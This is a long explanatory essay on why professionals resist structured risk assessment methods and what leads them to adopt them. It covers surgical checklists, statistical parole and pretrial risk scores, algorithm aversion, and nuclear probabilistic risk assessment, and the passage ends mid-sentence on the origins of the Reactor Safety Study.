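# Why practitioners resist structured risk assessment methods, and what leads them to adopt them

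## What a structured method is and what counts as adopting it

Structured risk assessment methods are fixed written procedures for judging or controlling risk. They limit the user's discretion and leave a record that others can check. Surgeons, parole boards, nuclear engineers, chemical companies, psychologists, intelligence analysts and AI developers have all encountered some version of them, usually when they were fairly content with their own judgement. Many objected, and where they gave way, the paperwork often spread faster than actual use of the methods.

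The same person can work from experience or from a procedure, and placing a central line shows the difference. A central line is a catheter that a doctor threads into a large vein leading to the heart. An experienced intensive-care doctor may have placed hundreds, and she ordinarily works from memory. She knows to wash her hands, clean the skin with antiseptic, drape the whole patient, wear a mask, hat, gown and gloves, and put a sterile dressing over the site, but nobody records whether she does. In 2001 Peter Pronovost, a critical-care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, wrote those five steps on a sheet of paper. According to the surgeon Gawande (2007), writing in *The New Yorker*, Pronovost first had nurses watch for a month, and doctors skipped at least one step in more than a third of patients. The next month the hospital authorised nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step. The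 doctors knew no more about infection than before, but nurses now had a written list to check their work against.

### What each kind of method constrains

A doctor who decides from experience, without a fixed procedure, is using unaided judgement, even if that judgement is good. A list of steps in a textbook does not count as a structured method either, because it leaves no record of whether anyone followed them. Structured methods differ mainly in which parts of the assessment they fix in advance.

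| What it constrains | Method | What the user can no longer do freely |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Checklist | Carry out the steps from memory and leave some out |
| Predictions | Statistical risk score, a formula that turns facts about a case into a probability | Weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next |
| Analysis plans | Preregistration, a time-stamped record of hypotheses and methods that researchers make before seeing the data | Choose the hypothesis or the test after seeing the results |
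| Reasoning | Structured analytic techniques (SATs), set procedures for intelligence analysts | Leave assumptions and rival explanations unwritten |
| Designs | Hazard analysis, in which engineers search a design systematically for ways it could fail | Call a plant safe on the strength of engineering experience |
| Disclosure | Model card, a short standard document on an AI model's uses, test results and limits | Decide afresh for each model what to tell outsiders |

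Some methods fit more than one row. An AI developer's frontier safety framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, commits the company to certain tests and to certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability level. The methods also differ in how much judgment they leave to the expert. A risk score can replace the expert's judgment, while an analyst who has worked through a structured technique can still write any conclusion. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, observed that people often resist even decision aids that leave their authority intact.

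### How a competent practitioner can be satisfied and wrong

A satisfied practitioner is a competent one who believes that current practice is good enough. This belief feels much the same whether or not it is true.

Kahneman had spent a career documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders get that feedback within minutes. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get it for their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

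Practitioners learn little from rare harms for the same reason. Gawande gives a national figure of 4% of central lines infected after ten days. If, for illustration, perfect technique halved that rate, a doctor who places fifty such lines a year would see one infection instead of two. A difference of one patient a year is hard to learn from, especially when the fever starts a week later, on a colleague's shift, in a patient with several other tubes. A practitioner can go a whole career without seeing a reactor accident or an operation on the wrong patient.

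Meanwhile, successes accumulate, and people attribute them to skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he knew each candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Even plentiful feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

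In *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, Fineberg (2013) listed among the obstacles to prevention that its successes are invisible and that people accept avoidable harm as normal. Intensive-care staff, for example, had long regarded line infections as a routine complication. When people see a harm as routine, they don't treat it as evidence that they should work differently.

All of this happened when England tried to copy Pronovost's work. More than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan had used his checklist as part of a larger programme, the Keystone project, and had reported a large fall in infections. From 2009 to 2011, an English programme called Matching Michigan recruited over 200 units to do the same. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) draws on about 910 hours of observation in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. One organiser described meeting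 senior people who insisted that England was already matching Michigan but did not know their own infection rates when asked. A senior nurse whose unit turned out to have a high rate said that "nobody ever looked to see whether we were any good".

The senior people had a point, though they had no way of knowing it. The first English units to join reported 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, compared with 7.7 in Michigan at the start, so English practice had been better.

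### Four forces that move practitioners

If practitioners stay that content with their present practice, something has to prompt them to change it. Four possible prompts recur. Evidence means results showing that a method reduces harm, or that present practice is worse than people supposed. A mandate is a requirement that a law, regulator, employer, funder or journal imposes, with some penalty for ignoring it. A triggering failure is an accident or scandal that makes existing practice hard to defend in public. An incentive is a gain to the practitioner from using the method, such as publication, lower cost, market access or legal protection.

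Evidence can lead practitioners to change, but only if the people it embarrasses accept it. In one English unit, data showing an unexpectedly high infection rate shocked the staff into rebuilding their practice, and the rate fell to zero. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that clinicians in other units dismissed high rates as poor data and did not change their practice.

People respond to mandates, but not always as intended. A nurse said that when hospital executives sent e-mails demanding the missing infection figures, staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how anyone inserted the lines.

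The classic example of a failure that led to a checklist is the 1935 crash of Boeing's Model 299 bomber at an Army flight competition. The pilot, who died, had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. He was the Army Air Corps' chief of flight testing, so it was hard to argue that pilots needed more experience. A group of test pilots wrote a checklist instead.

Incentives explain some otherwise odd spending. In an excerpt that CBS News carried, Gawande compared the central-line checklist with catheters coated in silver or other antimicrobials. The coated catheters cost a third more and reduced infections only slightly, yet hospitals spent tens of millions of dollars on them. Manufacturers promoted the catheters, while the checklist relied on Pronovost to promote it.

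In practice these forces act together, and their order may matter as much as their strength. Pronovost collected local evidence before obtaining the hospital's backing for the nurses. In several English units, local leaders who already wanted change used the national programme to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory.

### Paper adoption, faithful use and how to tell them apart

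"Adoption" can mean either paper adoption or faithful use. In paper adoption, people report or document a method but work largely as before. In faithful use, they carry out the method's steps as designed, while those steps can still change the decision.

Outsiders are most likely to overlook when a method is used. If a central-line checklist works, it does so because someone reads it while the doctor is inserting the line. Of the 17 participating English units, staff in only eight understood this, and only two units consistently used a checklist that way. The alternative was to complete it afterwards as an audit form, when it was too late to stop anyone from skipping a drape. Adopting a checklist only on paper does not prove that the underlying work is bad. In the same units, hand-washing and skin preparation were mostly very good. Leyshon, Turk and colleagues (2013), in *Hazardous to Your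 Health*, interviewed staff at three European hospitals about formal risk assessment and found signs that it had become a ritual, which national and local policies kept going for purposes such as avoiding blame.

Researchers measure adoption in three main ways, which can produce very different results for the same operating theatre. The easiest is self-report. In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey reported having introduced a surgical safety checklist, a list of points for the whole team to go through around an operation. A hospital can truthfully report this even if its staff don't use the checklist.

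A document audit goes one step further and counts completed forms, but it cannot show whether anyone was listening. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, cite a British study in which audits put checklist use at 95% of operations. Observers in the room saw active participation in 73% and complete sharing of the information in 55%.

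Of the three, only direct observation can establish faithful use, because it records both content and timing. Biffl and colleagues had ordinary operating-room staff watch 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals, as discreetly as possible. Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases but discussed the expected blood loss in 19%.

Observation is expensive and intrusive, and people behave better when they know someone is watching, which is why the Colorado observers kept quiet about what they were doing. Nobody has a good correction factor for the cheaper measures. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) found only 15 reports that compared such measures with direct observation. The accuracy of medical records varied widely from one clinical action to another, and the evidence on clinicians' self-reports was inconclusive.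 A self-reported figure of 90% is therefore probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

Whether a method counts as adopted also depends on what one measures. *The impact of central line insertion bundle on central line-associated bloodstream infection* covers 687 insertions in one intensive-care unit. Staff followed the hand-hygiene step every time, chose the recommended site 62% of the time, and got all four steps right in 55% of insertions. The unit could therefore accurately report adherence as 100% for hand hygiene or 55% for the full bundle. Physiotherapy adherence can be measured in so many ways that, according to *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* (2024), an earlier review of 43 reports found rates from 1% to 100%.

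Outside hospitals, observers often cannot watch a method being used, but they can look for evidence of its use in the work itself. They can compare a registered research plan with the published paper, or check whether the findings of a hazard study reached the engineering drawings.

### What partial use does to the measured benefit

The gap between paper and practice matters for a further reason: it can hide a real effect. Suppose a method cuts deaths by 40% when a team uses it faithfully and does nothing when the team merely fills in the form. If a quarter of teams use it faithfully, and their patients are no sicker or healthier than anyone else's, the overall fall in deaths is

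0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, or 10%.

A 10% fall in deaths is well worth having but very hard to detect. In a hospital system with a 2% death rate, about 200 patients would die in 10,000 operations before the method was introduced. In the next 10,000, deaths would fall to 120 if every team used the method faithfully, but only to 180 if a quarter of teams did. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 19, so a study of this size would detect the smaller improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, less than one time in five. Researchers would need about 73,000 operations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 3,900 for the full 40% fall.

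The assumption about patients is generous, because in a Dutch study that Biffl and colleagues discuss, teams completed the checklist less often in urgent cases and with sicker patients. If the quarter of operations where teams use the checklist faithfully accounts for only 15% of expected deaths, the overall fall in deaths shrinks to 6%. It is also risky to compare operations with completed and uncompleted checklists, because the uncompleted group has a disproportionate share of the sickest patients, which makes the checklist look better than it is.

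Dilution can also be used to excuse a useless method, because a disappointing result is just as consistent with a method that doesn't work as with an effective one that few people use properly. When hospitals in Ontario reported almost perfect checklist compliance but no fall in surgical deaths, some commentators suspected poor use. Biffl and colleagues thought it just as likely that confounding had exaggerated the benefit in the earlier, favourable studies. Without a separate measurement of how faithfully the checklist was used, we can't tell which explanation is right.

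### When resistance is correct

Treating every objector as an obstacle would be a mistake. Kahneman and Klein wrote that people resist formal aids "for both good and bad reasons", though they disagreed with each other about the proportion of each.

Sometimes the method is unproven. Leyshon and colleagues reviewed 34 articles on formal risk assessment in hospitals and found that most only described how to do it, with little evidence that it had reduced harm. It can also take more time than it appears to. The most common technique in those articles, in which a team lists every way a process could fail and the consequences, takes about ten hours per analysis, and staff are away from patients while they meet.

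A structured method may also fit the work badly. Team introductions, which Colorado surgical teams made in only 30% of operations, are of little use to people who operate together every week. A risk score needs many similar past cases and a measurable outcome, and it goes out of date if conditions change. Nichols's *Reality Check for Checklists* summarises a 2009 article in *The Lancet* by the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues, including Pronovost. The article argued that hospital care is more like an airline's baggage handling than a pilot's take-off, because the items vary, arrive in poor condition and change hands repeatedly. It concluded that a simple checklist can achieve "not much" on its own, and that an organisation that believes it has solved the problem may become less safe.

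The English units that made the least use of Matching Michigan had objections of this kind. Staff pointed out that the recommended steps had been national policy since 2007, that infections were already falling, and that the evidence for the new hats and masks was thin. The programme's evaluation partly supported them, since units still waiting to join improved as fast as those already in it. But some of these units based their confidence on unreliable infection counts. Without a reliable count, staff could not tell whether the objection was sound in their own hospital, as it was in some but not others.

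## Statistical prediction among clinicians, parole boards and judges

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting how people will behave. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and makes a judgment. Psychologists use this term even when the expert is a parole officer or a dean. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same people. He returned to them four decades later with William Grove, a colleague at the University of Minnesota. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported that the formula had done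 at least as well as the experts in every study, once they corrected the one that Meehl had first scored in the experts' favor.

In the oldest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and listed 21 facts about each, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences. He predicted outcomes by counting how many of the facts were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

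Experts did no better than a formula even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from an aptitude test, the school record, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the test and the school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

### Scoring one case

A hypothetical parole applicant shows how such a formula works. He is 23, has two previous convictions, has never been on parole and had a steady job at the time of his arrest.

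| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 at release | 2 | 2 |
| Previous convictions | 1 each, up to 3 | 2 |
| Broke the terms of an earlier parole | 2 | 0 |
| Held a job for six months before arrest | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

A clerk looks up the applicant's total score in a table of what happened to earlier parolees. If 350 of the 1,000 who scored 3 went back to prison within three years, the applicant's estimated risk is 35%. A 40-year-old with the same history would score 1, and his estimated risk might be 18%.

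Statisticians usually choose the points by finding the weights that would have best predicted past outcomes, but the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Burgess weighted every item equally, and Grove and Meehl cite many studies in which equal weights did remarkably well.

The parole board still has to decide whether 35% is too high a risk for release, because the formula doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

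### How often the formula won

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians, and many of them set out to prove it wrong. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole violation, success in training and business failure, among other subjects. The paper excluded any study in which the formula had information that the experts lacked, and in most of the remaining studies the experts had more information than the formula.

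Grove and colleagues took the median difference between the two methods in each study and put the differences on a common scale. They counted one method as clearly more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Grove and Meehl reported that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The experts therefore did about as well or better in 72 of 136 studies, or 53%. When Grove and colleagues analysed the data in other ways, the formula was clearly more accurate in as few as 33% of studies and the experts in as many as 16%. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate.

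In about half the studies the formula had no clear advantage, which clinicians could fairly cite in their defence. Grove and Meehl counted these ties in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. Meehl had once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That saving matters more to whoever pays for the conference than to the people who attend it. A stronger argument against the clinicians is that the eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. Nobody could identify a kind of case in which experts reliably did better, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

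Part of the explanation is that experts are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, and each formula predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The formula used no information the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's own weights in the same way every time.

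### The clinicians' objections

Most practitioners went on as before. Grove and Meehl listed 17 objections that they had heard, and answered each one, often with some impatience.

One objection to statistical prediction was that every patient is unique, so averages do not apply. Grove and Meehl answered with a thought experiment. A dictator makes you play Russian roulette and offers you two revolvers, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five. You will play only once, and nobody is exactly like you, but you would still choose the first. A prediction about one person is still a matter of probability, whether or not the expert puts a number on it.

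A better version of the objection is that formulas leave out rare facts. Meehl himself supplied the standard example. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would override the formula. Clinicians argued that such exceptions were common among their patients.

Some arithmetic shows why Grove and Meehl doubted this. Suppose an expert and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and disagree about 200. They are equally accurate on the other 800, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the expert were right in 120 of the disagreements, the expert would make 40 more correct predictions than the formula overall. Experts are seldom more accurate than formulas overall, so when they disagree with the formula, they cannot usually be right more than half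 the time.

Grove and Meehl acknowledged a gap in this argument. In many disagreements with the formula, the expert has no special fact like a broken leg and has merely weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Those errors could hide a smaller number of excellent overrides. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and advised clinicians to override the formula only on clear and compelling grounds. That leaves room for expert judgement, but much less than most clinicians wanted.

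Others objected that scoring people treats them as objects. Grove and Meehl replied that a doctor can choose penicillin based on statistics and still be kind to the patient. They argued that when a practitioner uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer, the patient suffers for the sake of the practitioner's feelings. This is a good answer when the practitioner is trying to help the person being assessed, as a doctor is, but it works less well for a parole board, which may keep someone in prison to protect other people.

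Clinicians also called the studies unfair because the experts in them had never had proper feedback on their mistakes. But in one of Goldberg's studies, participants received immediate feedback over 861 trials and still fell well short of a simple four-item formula. Feedback can also improve formulas. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had shown that even crude formulas often beat experts, called objections of this kind the "vacuum argument" because they set imagined evidence against evidence that researchers had collected.

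A related but more reasonable worry is that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. Grove and Meehl proposed having a trainee or clerk count the formula's hits and misses for a couple of years. They pointed out that clinicians hardly ever did this for their own predictions.

Grove and Meehl also considered whether practitioners resist statistical prediction because they fear for their jobs. If two social workers and a statistician can replace 20 people who write pre-sentence reports, the other 18 have reason to worry. But Grove and Meehl thought the biggest cause of resistance was poor scientific education, since many practitioners did not even know that anyone had compared statistical prediction with practitioners' judgment.

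### Seeing the formula make a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who saw a formula outperform them often became less willing to use it, which suggests that ignorance of a formula's accuracy is not the main obstacle to its adoption. In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answers. A second group watched a statistical model make the predictions, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own predictions or on the model's.

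The model's predictions were much better than people's own, correlating with the results at 0.53 compared with 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But people who had watched the model make predictions, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them across the five experiments saw it do better. Among only the people who had seen the model do better, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

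Confidence ratings suggest that people judge a model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, people who had not seen any predictions rated their confidence in the model at about 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 among those who had seen the model make predictions. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for a few dollars, so the result may not carry over to a psychiatrist with 20 years' experience. Professional pride may increase resistance to the model, since people were more willing to bet on it against a stranger than against themselves.

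The aversion is not universal. In later experiments, people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from another person, though this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters, some of them in national security, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. In matters of taste, such as jokes and films, people still preferred their friends' recommendations. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger.

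These findings are compatible. People often trust a formula at first, perhaps because they expect it to be nearly perfect, and lose that trust when they see it err. Parole scores often err in individual cases, even when their estimates for a group are exactly right. If a score correctly puts a group's risk of returning to prison at 35%, about a third of the people in that group will return.

### Leaving the expert the last word

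In the 1990s a group of Canadian psychologists developed a compromise for forensic psychiatry, the HCR-20, a guide to judging whether someone will be violent. The assessor rates 20 risk factors: ten about the person's history, such as earlier violence and substance misuse, five about their present mental state, and five about the circumstances they are likely to face. The assessor then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The guide does not call for adding up the ratings, and someone with only a few risk factors can still be high risk if one of them is alarming enough. Psychologists call this approach structured professional judgement.

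The HCR-20 makes sure that assessors consider the same facts and record them, which most case conferences do not do. But it leaves the expert to combine those facts, and Goldberg's imitation formulas suggest that experts lose accuracy at this step. By 2000, research suggested that structured approaches might make clinicians more accurate, although most of the evidence came from North America.

The strongest argument for the compromise may be that people will use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports a study in which 288 people predicted pupils' rankings on a maths test and could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% did. A third group could change the predictions for half of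 the pupils by any amount, and 73% chose the model. Every group that could make changes predicted more accurately than the group that had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use it.

People needed little freedom to adjust the model's predictions before they would choose to use it. Those who could move each prediction by 10 points moved it by less than 5 on average, and in a later experiment the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model. Over repeated rounds, people with limited freedom did better than people with unlimited freedom. This evidence suggests that the HCR-20 allows more discretion than it needs to, and that letting experts move a score by only one risk category might attract as many users with less loss of accuracy. However, predicting for a bonus in a laboratory is very different from making a decision about someone's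 liberty, and few psychiatrists would sign a report that they could not fully control.

### Kentucky makes the score compulsory

Courts adopted risk scores largely because legislatures and administrators wanted them. According to The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, nearly every US state and the federal system have introduced some form of risk assessment. The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, required a new tool for federal prisoners. Legislatures can require judges to receive a score, but making judges follow it is much harder.

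A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether a defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail, and whether to demand bail, a sum of money that the defendant forfeits by not returning to court. The score estimated how likely the defendant was to miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, release without money bail became the default, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

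The legal scholar Megan Stevenson later studied the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported from her study that the share of defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, with a larger increase among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, leaving at most about six points. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Ashley Spalding, a researcher at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the scores.

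Stevenson found that even at its height, the change in bail practice only slightly increased the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial. Many of those whom judges now released without bail would presumably have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial both increased. The score therefore did not let Kentucky judges release more people without reducing public safety, as supporters had hoped it would.

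Many judges had feared that courts would rely too heavily on the tools. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), a blog post introducing Stevenson's paper, warned that for some people the tools had become "not an aid to judgement, but a substitute for it". In Kentucky, however, the score did not replace much of judges' own judgement for long.

Judges have good reason to drift back. If a judge follows a low score and the defendant then hurts someone, the judge may be named in the newspaper, and Kentucky elects its judges. If the judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody finds out, because nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released. This also defeats the simple check that Grove and Meehl recommended, since a clerk can tally outcomes only for the people whom a judge released. A judge who overrides low scores too often may therefore never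 see evidence of it. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) also relates judges' use of scores in pretrial hearings to institutional tensions within the courts, not just to individual attitudes.

Kentucky was not unusual. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Virginia gives its judges a risk score at sentencing, and admirers had held up the state as a national model. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that its judges varied greatly in how they used the score. They also surveyed judges and found opinion divided. A court can therefore adopt a risk score formally without its judges using it in practice.

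### Race and the score

The most serious objection to risk scores in court is that they are based on past records, which reflect where police patrol and whom they arrest. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a formula that counts arrests will make Black defendants look more dangerous than they are. Meehl's generation barely discussed this problem. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, was among the prominent critics of risk scores.

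Defenders reply that judges read the same records and that nobody can inspect how a judge weighs them. The Law360 opinion piece *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* argued that designers can build statistical tools to reduce the bias in their data. To add an example, they could leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction. The piece also suggested that the real problem might be judges' reluctance to release people, and cited evidence that judges are more comfortable releasing low-risk defendants when treatment is available.

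Part of the dispute is about what fairness means. One common test is whether a score predicts equally well for defendants of different races. *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to a later Kentucky score. A score can pass the test and still wrongly label people in one group high risk more often than people in another. Suppose that in two racial groups, 60% of people labeled high risk are rearrested, as are 20% of those labeled low risk. If the score labels 500 of 1,000 people in group A high risk, and 250 of 1,000 in group B, then 33% of the people in group A who are not rearrested were labeled high risk, compared with 14% in group B.

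Of the 600 people in group A who were never rearrested, 200 (33%) had the high-risk label, compared with 100 of 700 (14%) in group B. Among people who were never rearrested, those in group A were more than twice as likely to have the label, even though it implies the same chance of rearrest in both groups. If the groups' overall rearrest rates differ, as they do here at 40% and 30%, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness, however good the statistics. And if the difference in rearrest rates itself comes from policing, a score can be unfair even when its label implies the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

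A risk score's effect on racial disparities depends on how judges use it as well as on its formula. Stevenson found that Kentucky's 2011 law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention, after allowing for different trends across the state's regions. This is evidence against the view that the score would reduce disparities. It only partly reassures those who feared the score would widen them, because judges often set it aside.

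### A witness nobody can cross-examine

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about AI tools, including predictive scores and chatbots, and heard several of the old objections again. One doctor said that "the best clinicians personalize their decisions around the patient". A public-sector interviewee said that a person's mistake can at least be explained, for instance as carelessness, while an algorithm's is harder to account for. This may partly explain why Dietvorst's participants forgave their own mistakes but not the model's.

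A legal expert raised an objection that Grove and Meehl's replies do not cover. Probation officers and other experts used to tell the court why they thought a defendant would reoffend, and the defence could question them about it. Now the defence lawyer gets a number, and the expert asked on the lawyer's behalf, "What am I supposed to do with that score?" Even if the score is more accurate than the probation officer, the defendant can no longer challenge the reasoning. A points table like the one for the invented parole applicant partly meets this objection, because a lawyer can check each item and dispute a wrong one, but a score from a model whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow does not.

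Some of the doctors were used to asking colleagues for a second opinion and arguing about it, which they could not do with a tool that gave one answer and no explanation. They spoke more warmly of chatbots, which they could question. One clinician said that colleagues who had shown little interest in AI tools were starting to try them, now that the hospital had given everyone access to its own secure chatbot.

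## Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power and at NASA

A parole score is based on the records of thousands of earlier parolees, some of whom went back to prison, but in the 1960s too few reactors had run for too short a time for nuclear engineers to work out the risk of a meltdown from experience. With probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts can estimate that risk without a record of meltdowns. They list the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, estimate how likely each step is from experience with ordinary pumps, valves and people, and multiply those probabilities to estimate how likely each sequence is.

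American reactor regulators distrusted probabilistic risk estimates for years. They then promoted one set of estimates too eagerly, publicly withdrew their support for part of the study that had produced it, and eventually built probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into their rules. NASA gave up on such calculations in the 1960s, reportedly because an early one was so discouraging, and returned to them only after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

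### Two pumps and a shared cause

A PRA consists mainly of two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and runs forward in time, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree runs backward from one failure to its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure, analysts add their probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small. If several things must fail together, they multiply the probabilities.

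An imaginary reactor loses its normal cooling pump once every ten years on average. It has two backup pumps, and either can do the job alone. A backup pump fails if it has no power (probability 0.004), if its valve sticks (0.003) or if its motor breaks (0.003), so the fault tree gives each pump a failure probability of about 0.01. The event tree has three endings.

| After the normal pump fails | Calculation | Times per year |
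|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First backup fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both backups fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The last line is the accident, and its frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year.

That answer is correct only if the backup pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each pump has a probability of 0.009 of failing on its own. The accident frequency becomes

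0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.000108,

or about 1 in 10,000 a year. Each pump is exactly as reliable as before, but the accident is nearly 11 times as likely.

An engineer who overlooks the shared cause will also choose the wrong remedy. A third backup pump would reduce the risk by only about 7% if the mechanic can make the same mistake on all three, although the first calculation implies it would make the accident 100 times rarer. Halving the number of shared failures, perhaps by having different people service each pump, would reduce the risk by almost half without a new pump.

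### Why reactor engineers distrusted the numbers

Engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, listed the accidents they considered credible, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe. The AEC required every design to withstand these accidents with a wide margin. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official history (Bartel, 2016), gives a meteor strike as an example of a possible accident that was not on the list. The design rules were strict and written down, but the engineers used unaided judgement to decide which accidents were credible.

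They had some reason to prefer this. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster by breaking it into a chain of small malfunctions. The company gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months because its engineers could not think of every path to failure, its failure records were in the wrong form, and its statisticians did not understand reactors.

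Four years later the AEC published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident its experts could imagine. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the estimate as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts on how likely such an accident was and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. Some experts refused to give a number because they did not want to encourage the idea that anyone could know it.

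The accident probabilities calculated in the 1960s seemed to justify the people who had refused to calculate them. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion. General Electric later put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense", and other experts put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. General Electric's figure treated component failures as independent, but a shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

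Hanauer had three objections to PRA in general. Analysts could not be sure that they had thought of every way a system could fail, that their model matched what would really happen, or that they had enough data on how often parts broke. All three objections were sound, and the first still applies.

### A study meant to bury another study

The AEC commissioned a full PRA largely for reasons that had little to do with engineering. In 1964 Congress had asked it to update WASH-740, hoping for a more comforting result. Reactors had grown, so the new worst case was far worse, at perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish the update. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of nuclear testing, asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. A federal court then ordered the agency to take environmental hazards more seriously, the new Environmental Protection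 Agency wanted proof that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider, and a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the update.

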